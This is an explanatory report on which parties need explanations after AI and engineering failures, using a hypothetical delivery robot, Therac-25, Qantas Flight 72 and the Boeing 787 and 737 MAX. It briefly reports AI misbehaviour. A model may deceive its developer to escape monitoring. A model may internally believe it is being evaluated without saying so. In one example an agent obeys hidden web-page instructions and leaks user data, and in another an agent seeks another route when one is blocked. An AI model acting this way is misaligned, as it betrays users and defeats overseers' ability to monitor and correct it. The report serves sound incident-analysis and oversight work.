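# Who needs an explanation of an AI failure, and why

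## What counts as an explanation, and who asks for one

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes or nearly causes harm. People also call it an incident once someone reports or investigates it. Legal definitions are narrower and differ on near misses. The European Union's AI Act requires reporting only when harm has already occurred. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

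After an AI system fails, the company that built it, the company that runs it, the authority that licensed it, the insurer, the court and the person who got hurt all ask why. Each has something different to do next, so an explanation that helps one can be useless to another. A field of AI research works on explaining what goes on inside trained models, but it is far from clear which of these people need that kind of explanation.

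### Four answers to "why?"

Suppose a delivery robot is driving along a pavement at dusk. A man has crouched to tie his daughter's shoe. The robot runs into him and he breaks his wrist. Why did it happen?

One answer comes from the robot's log. The robot was moving at 6 km/h. Its camera picked up a low shape 1.8 seconds before the collision, the software labelled it a bag, and the brakes came on at contact. Two passers-by confirm that the man was crouching. This is an *event record*, an account of what happened and when, drawn from logs, transcripts, sensor data and witnesses.

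What investigators can learn from a machine's record depends on what the machine stored. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged an accident with volunteers playing a warehouse crew, one of them in a powered suit that helps with lifting. They then brought in investigators who had not seen the script. A data logger took twelve readings from the suit every second. All of them went to zero when the wearer fell, so the investigators could be confident that the suit had lost power, but the log held no data on why. The investigators also could not settle whether the wearer had pushed a colleague in an earlier scuffle. The suit's arms had not moved, which suggested that he had not, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log.

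At the robot company, engineers replay the recorded scene through the software, changing one thing at a time. When the man is standing, the robot brakes. When he is crouching but the robot is moving at 4 km/h, the software has more time to process the scene and corrects its label, and the robot stops in time. A *causal test* is evidence, obtained by re-running or varying the situation, that changing one factor would have changed the outcome. Posture and speed both pass this test, so anyone who wants to name a single cause has to choose between them.

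A developer can have a good record of its changes and still lack a test of what caused a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had made the changes. The company could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the flattery.

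People often ask for the *root cause*, the earliest factor in a causal chain whose removal would prevent the failure from recurring. A chain may have several root causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. The developer didn't filter the agent's inputs well enough, and somebody planted the instructions. Better filtering would help, as would blocking sites known to carry such text, but different people may be responsible for each repair.

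Suppose researchers examine the robot's neural network and find that its internal signal for "person" depends mostly on a head well above the ground. That is an *internal mechanism*, an account of the computation inside the system that produced the behaviour. The engineers knew from the replay that crouching mattered, but not how. Someone who knew only the mechanism could not tell whether it produced the label that evening, since a dirty lens might have led to the same one, and would learn nothing about speed.

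The last answer is an *account of responsibility*, a statement of which people decided what, on what grounds, and whether those grounds were good enough. In the spring the company that runs the robots raised their top speed from 4 to 6 km/h to fit in more deliveries. The manager who approved the change had a test report that listed figures close to the ground at dusk as a known weakness. Nobody will find the manager's decision by looking inside the network, and knowing about it doesn't help an engineer who has to make the network recognise a crouching man.

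### What interpretability is

*Interpretability* is research that tries to explain a trained model's internal computation in terms people can understand. It is needed because developers of modern AI design the training procedure, and the procedure then sets the numbers the model computes with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word slightly more broadly, for any effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, beyond observing its outputs. It calls the branch that studies internal mechanisms "mechanistic interpretability".

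A causal test can be done without looking inside the software, as the engineers did when they replayed the robot's evening. Interpretability researchers also run causal tests, but they alter an internal component and observe what changes.

A recent tool produces readings of a language model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn such a list into a written description and another copy to turn the description back into numbers. The pair scores better the more closely these numbers match the originals. Anthropic used the tool when auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal state reflected a belief that it was being evaluated, though its written output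 never mentioned an evaluation. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful to the model, so the researchers checked these findings by independent methods.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts knowledge of a network's mechanisms as understanding if it lets a person predict the network's behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as closer control. This standard is useful for thinking about failures because the people who ask why one happened have practical goals. Some researchers now aim at those goals directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists finding the causes of unwanted behaviour among the current priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed at a full account of how models work.

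### Who has to act

The parties to a failure are easiest to tell apart by what each must do about it.

| Party | The act | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Repair the system | Retrain the network, or add a sensor for low obstacles |
| Deployer (whoever runs the system) | Keep it running, restrict it or withdraw it | Go back to 4 km/h |
| Regulator | Grant, suspend or restore permission to operate | Suspend the permit for the city's pavements |
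| Safety investigator | Recommend changes that prevent a repeat | Propose a speed limit after dark for every such robot |
| Insurer | Price the risk, refuse it, or pay a claim | Raise the premium for next year |
| Court | Decide who must pay for the harm | Weigh the manager's decision against the developer's design |
| Victim | Seek compensation | Choose whom to sue |
| User | Rely on the system, or contest what it decides | Go on ordering by robot, or stop |

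Two of these parties may want the same facts and still need separate inquiries. A *safety investigation* aims to prevent recurrence and stays apart from any finding of blame. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that, by law, what investigators collect after a major aviation accident may be used only for safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Airlines and hospitals often keep their internal safety teams separate too, because staff speak more openly if their words cannot reach a disciplinary hearing.

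The parties are also in very unequal positions. The same paper describes a hypothetical care robot that fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and the manufacturer might lack the means to find out. Official incident reporting could narrow that gap, but its designers have not agreed on its purpose. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on whether an incident report should contain enough information for a causal analysis or only flag events that deserve one. The European Commission at first asks companies only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves root causes to a final report. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, asks from the outset whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

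### What researchers say people need

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, made one of the fuller attempts to match explanations to the people who want them. They list eight classes of stakeholder:

- prediction-recipients, such as mortgage applicants and patients, whom a system affects though somebody else usually operates it
- end users, such as car drivers
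- expert users, such as clinicians
- regulatory agencies
- service providers, who put a system forward for approval and vouch for it
- accident and incident investigators
- lawyers and courts
- insurers

Developers fall mostly outside their scope, because much earlier work had concentrated on them.

They then name six purposes for an explanation. *Clarity* about the model or its output comes first, since the others depend on it. *Compliance* means checking a system against law, regulation or best practice. People seek *confidence* before they act on an output, and *consent and control* when they want to keep their autonomy in dealing with a system. Others want to *challenge* an output or support the system's *continual improvement*. The timing and scope of an explanation vary with its purpose. A regulator deciding on approval needs an account of the whole model before anyone deploys it, while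 a person with a grievance needs an account of a single output afterwards.

The explainability methods that McDermid and colleagues survey are mostly older and simpler than the tools in the previous section. Many of them score how much each input contributed to an output. Some do this by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes, which is closer to a causal test on the model than to an account of its internal mechanism.

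They argue that such methods describe a model but do not justify it. A method may show that a model gives a feature a large weight, which it does because the feature helped it produce accurate results in training. Somebody who asks whether it was right to rely on that feature wants an account of responsibility, in the terms used above, and that has to come from the people who chose the data and settled the trade-offs. In their example, two neural networks predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. The networks are almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%, but a feature-importance method showed that the second gave noticeable weight to the patient's age and gender and the first almost none. A regulator would certainly want to know this, and might then ask for an account of responsibility. Yet McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding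 that the first network is less biased, because withholding such characteristics from a model rarely removes the risk of bias.

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) instead distinguishes four communities: developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Developers and theorists tend to ask whether the system works as designed, while users and ethicists tend to ask whether it does the right thing. "Users" here includes everyone a system affects, so an insurance company's director is in the same group as the customers its AI tool assesses, even though a customer may want to challenge a decision that the director wants to defend. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) separate affected parties from users, and add developers, deployers and regulators. From more than 100 publications, they collected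 29 things that people want from AI systems, including fairness, safety and usability. They also make a useful distinction between whether a system is fair and whether a person can tell if it is, and explanations help mainly with the second.

This literature mostly lacks observations of people after a failure. McDermid and colleagues drew their six purposes from their own experience with developers, industry and regulators, and called for empirical study. Langer and colleagues say more bluntly that most of their sources only claim that explanations would meet the need in question, and that where a source named no stakeholder, they supplied one, mostly by common sense. The gap is worst for insurers, whom McDermid and colleagues include in their eight classes of stakeholder but omit from the table that matches stakeholders to methods. That table mentions courts in a footnote.

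Some researchers have asked people what they want explained. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes earlier work that presented scenarios from nuclear settings to 16 people and recorded what they wanted to know. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that people move between roles and adopt viewpoints other than their own. This is a good reason to classify acts rather than people. Some evidence on behaviour comes from a 2020 study of 20 organisations, which Jessica Newman reports in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. Most of the organisations' explainability tools served their own engineers, but this was in routine work, where there was no harm to account for.

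*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) is the nearest thing to a study of what happens after AI failures. It analyses 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports. Only 48 entries included a response from a developer, a deployer or another party. Accountability was no better when there was an identifiable company behind the system. Many incidents in which a large technology firm had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the greatest demand for legislation. The proportions are unreliable because the database reflects what journalists cover and what its editors tag. Still, the pattern suggests that we shouldn't assume someone will act once those responsible for a failure are known.

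### Four grounds and one test

Interpretability research might be useful after an AI failure in four ways. The first is *rectification*, repairing a system so that the failure does not recur. A developer who knows the mechanism behind the failure may repair the right thing. The second is *licensing*, official permission to sell or operate a system, including its suspension and return. A regulator who could see inside a model might rely less on the company's word. The third is *liability*, the legal responsibility to pay for harm. Lawyers who knew the mechanism might find it easier to prove a defect. The fourth is *contestability*, the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. Someone who knew how the system reached the decision might know what to challenge.

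Each ground can hold without the others, since a finding that transforms a repair may be of no use in court. A ground holds in a particular case if knowing the internal mechanism would have changed what a party did, for example by leading it to repair a different part, leave a permit in force, or charge a higher premium. It is not enough that the party would have felt better informed. Because the test is about what people would have done, the best evidence is what they asked for at the time and how they used what they got.

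In the robot case, people may or may not need to know the mechanism. The replay has already shown that the software fails on crouching men, so the developer can add crouching people to the training data without knowing the mechanism. But a network that detects people by a head well above the ground may also miss small children and people in wheelchairs, and nobody has tested it on them. A developer who knew that would make a wider repair, and a deployer might take the robots off the street outside a nursery. In court, the mechanism may hardly matter if the claim depends on the manager's decision to raise the speed. If the developer argues that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, the victim's lawyer may want to know whether inspecting the network would have revealed it.

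## Therac-25 and Qantas Flight 72: repair with the wrong cause and with no final cause

The developer of the delivery robot could begin a repair with only a replay. Two failures of conventional software, in the Therac-25 and on Qantas Flight 72, show how far a repair can get when the explanation is incomplete and what happens when it is wrong. Programmers wrote the software in both cases line by line, so its makers could inspect how it worked at any time. Even so, the maker of the Therac-25 misdiagnosed its failure for months, and the maker of the Flight 72 software never learned what triggered its failure.

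### A repair for the wrong fault

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of the US and Canadian regulators.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target and passed through a filter before it reached the patient. A turntable put the target and filter in the beam's path for X-rays, or magnets that spread out the weaker beam for electrons. In a third position, a mirror let the operator line up the patient using ordinary light, with the beam off. The great danger in such a machine is a strong beam with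 the wrong equipment in front of it. AECL's earlier models had hardware interlocks, which are switches and circuits that physically keep the beam off unless everything is in place. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25, and relied on software.

A normal treatment is around 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation in use at the time.

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose | First explanation |
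|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads | AECL told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | A faulty microswitch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | "Cause unknown" |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads | An electric shock |
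| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 rads in the hospital's re-creation, 25,000 in AECL's | A software error |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads | A different software error |

In Hamilton, the machine shut down after five seconds and its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed a key to proceed, which was standard practice, and the same thing happened. After the fifth pause, the operator could no longer proceed.

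AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected one of the three microswitches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, because an error in a single switch could leave the position ambiguous. They wired in the error they assumed had occurred and found some real weaknesses in the design. AECL then changed the system so that the computer could still work out the position if one switch failed. It told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet in its final report on the incident to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, AECL admitted that it could not be firm about the cause and could "only suspect".

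Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in Yakima in 1987, but nobody can now confirm this.

Repairing a weakness that hadn't caused the accident did harm mainly by making people confident in the Therac-25. In December 1985 a woman in Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip after treatment on a machine with the new switch system. The staff considered her chemotherapy as a possible cause and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible. The hospital's physicist later cited the claimed improvement and wrote that "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

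AECL also passed over a better repair. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a sensor, independent of the computer, to check the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked for it in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January. AECL did not install it. The regulator also wanted the machine to end a treatment when it detected a wrong dose rate, but AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could continue, from five to three.

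### How a physicist and an operator reproduced the fault

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the other entries and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient when she pressed the key to proceed. He had felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. The second dose hit him as he was getting up to find help, and he died five months later.

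Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm found no sign of one, and on 7 April the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks afterwards.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They depended on her memory because the machine kept no audit trail. Leveson and Turner report that, after many attempts, Hager and the operator got the message to appear and found that it did so only when they typed the correction quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the fault at will. When an AECL engineer rang the next day to say he couldn't reproduce it, Hager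 told him to type faster, and the engineer then succeeded.

That causal test told AECL where to look in the code. The fault was a *race condition*, an error in which the outcome depends on the timing of routines that run at once:

1. The operator entered "x" and reached the bottom line of the screen, and the software marked the data as complete.
2. One routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and started to adjust a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
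3. That routine should have watched for corrections the whole time. It watched only while a certain flag was on, and the software switched the flag off after the first of several delays.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line before the eight seconds were up. The routine missed the change.
5. A second routine, which controlled the turntable, picked up the change and moved the equipment for electrons into place.
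6. Nothing in the software compared the turntable with the beam settings, so the machine fired a beam set for X-rays with no target or filter in the way.

The radiation overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so the display showed a dose that was too low. AECL first sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger, or explain why the key had to be disabled. AECL's lasting fix kept the flag on until all the magnets were set and added a check on whether the operator was still editing.

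### A second fault, and a machine that hid the first

The overdose in January 1987 happened with the turntable at the mirror position, where the operator had been checking the patient's alignment. During setup, the software ran a routine several hundred times. Each run added one to a counter, and the software checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th run it went back to zero and the software skipped the check. Leveson and Turner explain that the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment. The beam came on at full energy with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in place.

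The causal test that had worked in Tyler did not help here because investigators could not reproduce the fault. To trigger it, a tester would have had to press the button during one particular run in 256. AECL spent a week ruling out the hardware and then found the error by going through the software. This is the best evidence in the Therac-25 story that knowing the internal mechanism is valuable. Knowing the mechanism also made the fix easy, since AECL only had to set the variable to a fixed number instead of adding to it.

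The FDA did not think this was enough. One of its directors wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not find every way the software might fail, and that past experience gave him little reason to think the known errors were the last. In February 1987 the FDA had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment, and it demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final set of repairs, in July 1987, included the independent position sensor that the Hamilton consultant had recommended 22 months earlier, and a circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse. Edward Miller of the FDA wrote that year, in a paper that Leveson and Turner quote, that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

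There was already evidence that his trust was well placed. The Therac-20, an older model, shared some of its software with the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began training on a Therac-20. Novices edited the settings in unusual ways. After hearing about Tyler, Borger experimented and traced the blown fuses to the same bug. The Therac-20 had kept its independent protective circuits, which stopped the beam from turning on, so the bug that killed patients in Texas was only a nuisance in Chicago. The engineers who designed those circuits didn't need to know that the bug existed.

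### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The fullest account is the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2011).

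The trouble had begun two minutes before the first drop, in one of three units that supply the flight computers with data such as speed and altitude. The unit started sending brief false values, or spikes, among the correct ones, and marked many of the spikes as valid. Some were false values for the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when they receive a high value.

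For most measurements the computers used the middle one of the three values, which makes a single bad unit nearly harmless. Angle of attack was an exception. Two of its three sensors sat close together on the right side of the aircraft, and in a sideways slip both could be wrong in the same direction. Airbus therefore had the computers average the values from units 1 and 2, and added a filter against bad data:

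- If either value strayed too far from the middle one, the computers held the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
- If the stray value lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next pair of values without comparing them with the third.

The first spike lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. A second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers averaged its 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3 degrees from the other unit and acted on the result, about 26 degrees. For 1.8 seconds the captain's control stick could have had no effect.

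The flight recorder data was too coarse to show all this, because it kept only one of the 16 angle-of-attack values the faulty unit sent each second. Airbus used simulations to reconstruct the missing detail. The first showed that the recorded movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt an aircraft up or down, fully accounted for the drop, which ruled out turbulence. The second showed that the pilots' inputs did not account for the elevators' movement. Airbus then simulated two spikes 1.2 seconds apart and varied the length of the second. The result matched the recording when the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds past the end of the hold.

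Investigators only partly explained the spikes. They found that the unit's processor had combined the value of one measurement with the label of another, but they never established why. After tests and analysis, they judged a software bug, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference all unlikely. That included interference from a naval radio station near Learmonth, which had attracted a lot of public interest. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but the investigators had too little evidence to tell and no practical way to test the units for it. The ATSB knew of only three such failures in over 128 million hours of operation. Two were in the same unit, which suggested some marginal weakness in its hardware.

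The repairs went ahead anyway. Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews how to recognise the failure and switch the unit off, and in November European regulators made the procedure compulsory. On 27 December another Qantas A330 had the same failure. Its crew switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a drop. The unit kept sending its other data, so Airbus revised the procedure in January. By November 2009, two years before the investigators published their final report, Qantas's A330s had new software. It no longer used the 1.2-second hold and rejected any unit whose angle-of-attack readings were inconsistent or jumped about.

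### Why the investigators left out blame

The ATSB report lists Airbus's development work as a contributing factor in the accident because the work "did not fully consider the potential effects of frequent spikes". In a claim for damages, that finding would be close to an allegation of negligence. The report tells readers not to take its findings as assigning blame or liability, and treats this one as a problem for Airbus to fix. Airbus changed its guidelines for system designers.

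The rule behind this comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, uses the annex to set standards for accident investigation. Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and keeps any proceedings about blame or liability separate. Companies, like individual staff, have more reason to be open with an investigator who cannot punish them. Airbus ran the simulations that exposed the flaw in its own algorithm. It would have had good reason to be less open if the investigators had also been deciding what it owed the passengers.

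The separation also affects what counts as a finding. The ATSB calls something a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. More than 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened, which meets that standard. The finding can help an airline prevent injuries, but it doesn't settle whether those passengers deserve less compensation.

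US law supports the separation with a rule of evidence. A federal statute bars the parties to a civil claim for damages from using any part of an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US counterpart of the ATSB. Under NTSB regulations, the bar covers the Board's own report, which contains its conclusions and its finding of probable cause. Lawyers may still use individual investigators' factual reports, and NTSB staff may testify about facts but not give opinions on the cause. A victim can therefore get much of the event record from the public inquiry, but must pay experts to argue about causes and responsibility.

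Nobody ever officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. In one lawsuit, the AECL employees who testified could say nothing about the education or experience of the single programmer who had written the software. The parties settled before the lawyers could question him, and Leveson and Turner never learned anything about his background. A settlement compensates the victim without giving anyone else a reason to keep looking for an explanation. The lawsuits did produce some explanation, though. Much of what Leveson and Turner know about the second overdose in Tyler comes from the operator's sworn testimony.

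### Removing a cause and adding a barrier

Some repairs *remove a cause* so that the failure doesn't start. Others *add a barrier* that stops the failure from doing harm once it has started. To remove a cause, an engineer has to identify it correctly. AECL's new switch system was meant to handle a broken switch, but it did nothing about the errors in the Therac-25's software. Northrop Grumman, which made the A330's data units, was more cautious. The ATSB says there was limited potential to redesign the units without knowing the exact failure mechanism, so the company instead made them better at detecting bad transmissions and cutting them off.

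A barrier can protect against a failure even if nobody knows the original cause. The new software on the A330 protects the aircraft from spikes whether they come from a stray particle or a weak chip. US regulators later took a similar approach with the Boeing 787, letting it fly again with better protection around its batteries although nobody had fully explained why they had failed.

Airbus could repair the Qantas 72 failure without explaining the fault in the data unit because it understood completely how two spikes got through its filter, and every failure of this kind had to get through the filter that way to move the aircraft. The case therefore doesn't show that engineers can repair what they don't understand. The new software is a barrier if the account starts with the data unit, but it removes a cause if the account starts with the flaw in the filter.

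The Therac-20's circuits are a purer case, because their designers only had to know which states of the machine were dangerous. That is often much easier to find out than everything that could lead to those states, but the approach only works when an instrument can detect the harm, such as a beam that is too strong.

### When a barrier fails

A safeguard protects only against failures it can detect. According to an FDA report, AECL's quality assurance manager believed that the changes planned after Tyler, which hospitals had not yet received, would have prevented the 1987 overdose in Yakima. It is doubtful that the main hardware change, a circuit that cut the beam after one excessive pulse, would have done so. The circuit took its readings from chambers in the path of the beam, and Leveson and Turner note that no chamber was in the path when the turntable was at the mirror position. An independent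 check on the turntable's position would have caught that error, but it would probably have missed the errors in Tyler, where the turntable was in the correct position for electrons and the beam was wrong. The machine therefore needed both the circuit and the turntable check.

Where a check sits in a system also matters. The A330's data units tested whether values were within a plausible range, but they did so before the step at which the values and labels got mixed up. Most of the spikes would have passed even if the test had come later. A barrier that shares a component with the thing it guards is weaker still, and Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

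Some barriers depend on people, and people get used to alarms. The Therac-25 paused during the overdoses, but it paused so often that operators had learned to press the key and carry on. A therapist at one clinic counted about 40 dose-rate warnings on some days. The pilots of Qantas 72, by contrast, were paying close attention to a stream of warnings, but most of them were spurious, and the one message that would have told them to switch off the unit's air data did not appear in time.

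A barrier can also hide a fault until someone removes the barrier. The blown fuses in Chicago were evidence of a serious bug, but there was little reason to investigate them as long as nobody got hurt. AECL reused Therac-20 routines in a machine without the same protection. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors on the grounds that extensive testing and use had reduced them. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

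Any barrier can itself go wrong. The filter that let the spikes through on Qantas 72 was a barrier against bad data. Airbus had redesigned it in the early 1990s, after flight tests revealed a problem with the first version, and the redesign introduced a flaw that went unnoticed through more than 28 million flight hours.

Unlike a race condition or a false reading, an AI agent can try another route when one is blocked. A developer who repairs a language model by blocking one route to a harmful action may therefore still need to find out what leads the model to attempt the action.

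## The Boeing 787 and 737 MAX: what regulators needed to ground and to re-approve an aircraft

Airbus and AECL had to decide how to repair a machine. After a serious failure, a regulator has to decide whether to stop people from using the machine while it is being repaired, and later whether to let them use it again. For aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes these decisions in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes them in most of Europe.

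Grounding an aircraft and approving one have different legal tests. EASA's guidance on safety orders describes approval as a demonstration that a product complies with the applicable safety requirements, and the manufacturer has to provide it. The agency can declare an aircraft unsafe without knowing the cause, as long as it has factual evidence from service, analysis or tests that something may happen that would kill people or leave the crew much less able to cope.

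### Two battery failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at a gate in Boston. The smoke came from a lithium-ion battery in the rear equipment bay, where a mechanic saw two flames. The passengers and crew had already left, but one firefighter suffered minor injuries. On 16 January a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 soon after take-off in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing.

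Boeing had calculated that a cell in one of these batteries would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the whole 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed.

The FAA grounded the US fleet that day. It ordered airlines to modify the battery system, or take another step it approved, before the next flight. It had not yet approved any modification, so the aircraft stayed grounded. The FAA cited the release of flammable fluid, heat and smoke on two aircraft, which could damage critical systems, but it did not name a cause. Other countries followed, and all 50 of the 787s Boeing had delivered stopped flying.

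Five days after the grounding, AIN's *NTSB Finding Adds Wrinkle to 787 Battery Probe* (2013) reported that the flight recorder showed the Boston battery within its limit of 32 volts, which pointed away from overcharging, the most obvious cause. Boeing's safety analysis had found no other way for a cell to vent with fire, and Boeing had built its main protection against fire around overcharging. If anything, the finding strengthened the case for keeping the fleet on the ground.

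### Back in the air without a cause

Boeing had known that a short circuit inside a cell was possible, but it expected the damage to stay in that cell. In Boston, one cell overheated, and then the other seven did too. Boeing had only thin evidence for its expectation. About 14,000 industrial cells from the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had run without a failure. In 2006 GS Yuasa had driven a nail through one cell of a preproduction battery to force a short circuit, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. But that battery differed from the final design, and the NTSB found that GS Yuasa had not tested under the most severe conditions the battery could meet in service.

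The FAA approved Boeing's changes on 19 April 2013, and its order allowing modified aircraft to fly took effect a week later, 100 days after the grounding. The changes worked at three levels:

- **The cell.** Boeing reduced the voltage range, improved the drainage of condensation, fitted locking nuts to stop terminals working loose, and tightened manufacturing tests.
- **The battery.** More insulation separated each cell from its neighbours, so that one failure was less likely to spread.
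- **The aircraft.** A sealed steel enclosure surrounded the battery, with a titanium duct to carry heat and gas outside.

The changes to the cell were precautions against several possible causes, and the FAA could not know whether any of them addressed the real one. It didn't need to know, because the enclosure would contain a fire whatever started it.

The NTSB adopted its final report in November 2014, 19 months after the FAA approved the changes. The agency traced the fire to a short circuit in cell 5 or cell 6 but could not determine what caused the short circuit, partly because the heat destroyed the evidence. Its investigators had seen wrinkled windings and stray metal particles in GS Yuasa's production, either of which can cause a short circuit. The Japan Transport Safety Board could not conclusively identify the mechanism either, but thought cold nights had possibly contributed.

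In its statement of probable cause, quoted by FlightGlobal, the NTSB also named Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice. Its main recommendation was that manufacturers deliberately overheat one cell in an installed battery and show that nothing dangerous gets out. In January 2014, a cell vented in a parked 787 at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the new enclosure contained the damage.

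### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX needed a fuller explanation than the 787 before it could return to service. Engineers can contain a battery fire in a steel box, but they have no similar way to contain software that moves the aircraft's control surfaces.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, so they tended to lift the nose at a high angle of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle as the FAA's rules required. If the angle of attack grew too large while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

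The A330 in the Qantas accident had three angle-of-attack sensors. The MAX had two, and MCAS used only one of them on any flight. A single bad sensor could therefore set off this sequence:

1. The sensor reported a high angle of attack when the aircraft was flying normally.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds, and the nose dropped.
3. The pilot pressed the trim switches on the control wheel, which stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back.
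4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS responded to the same false reading and started again.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high. In 2016, after flight tests showed poor handling near a stall at low speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that a crew should be able to manage, and assumed pilots would respond within seconds.

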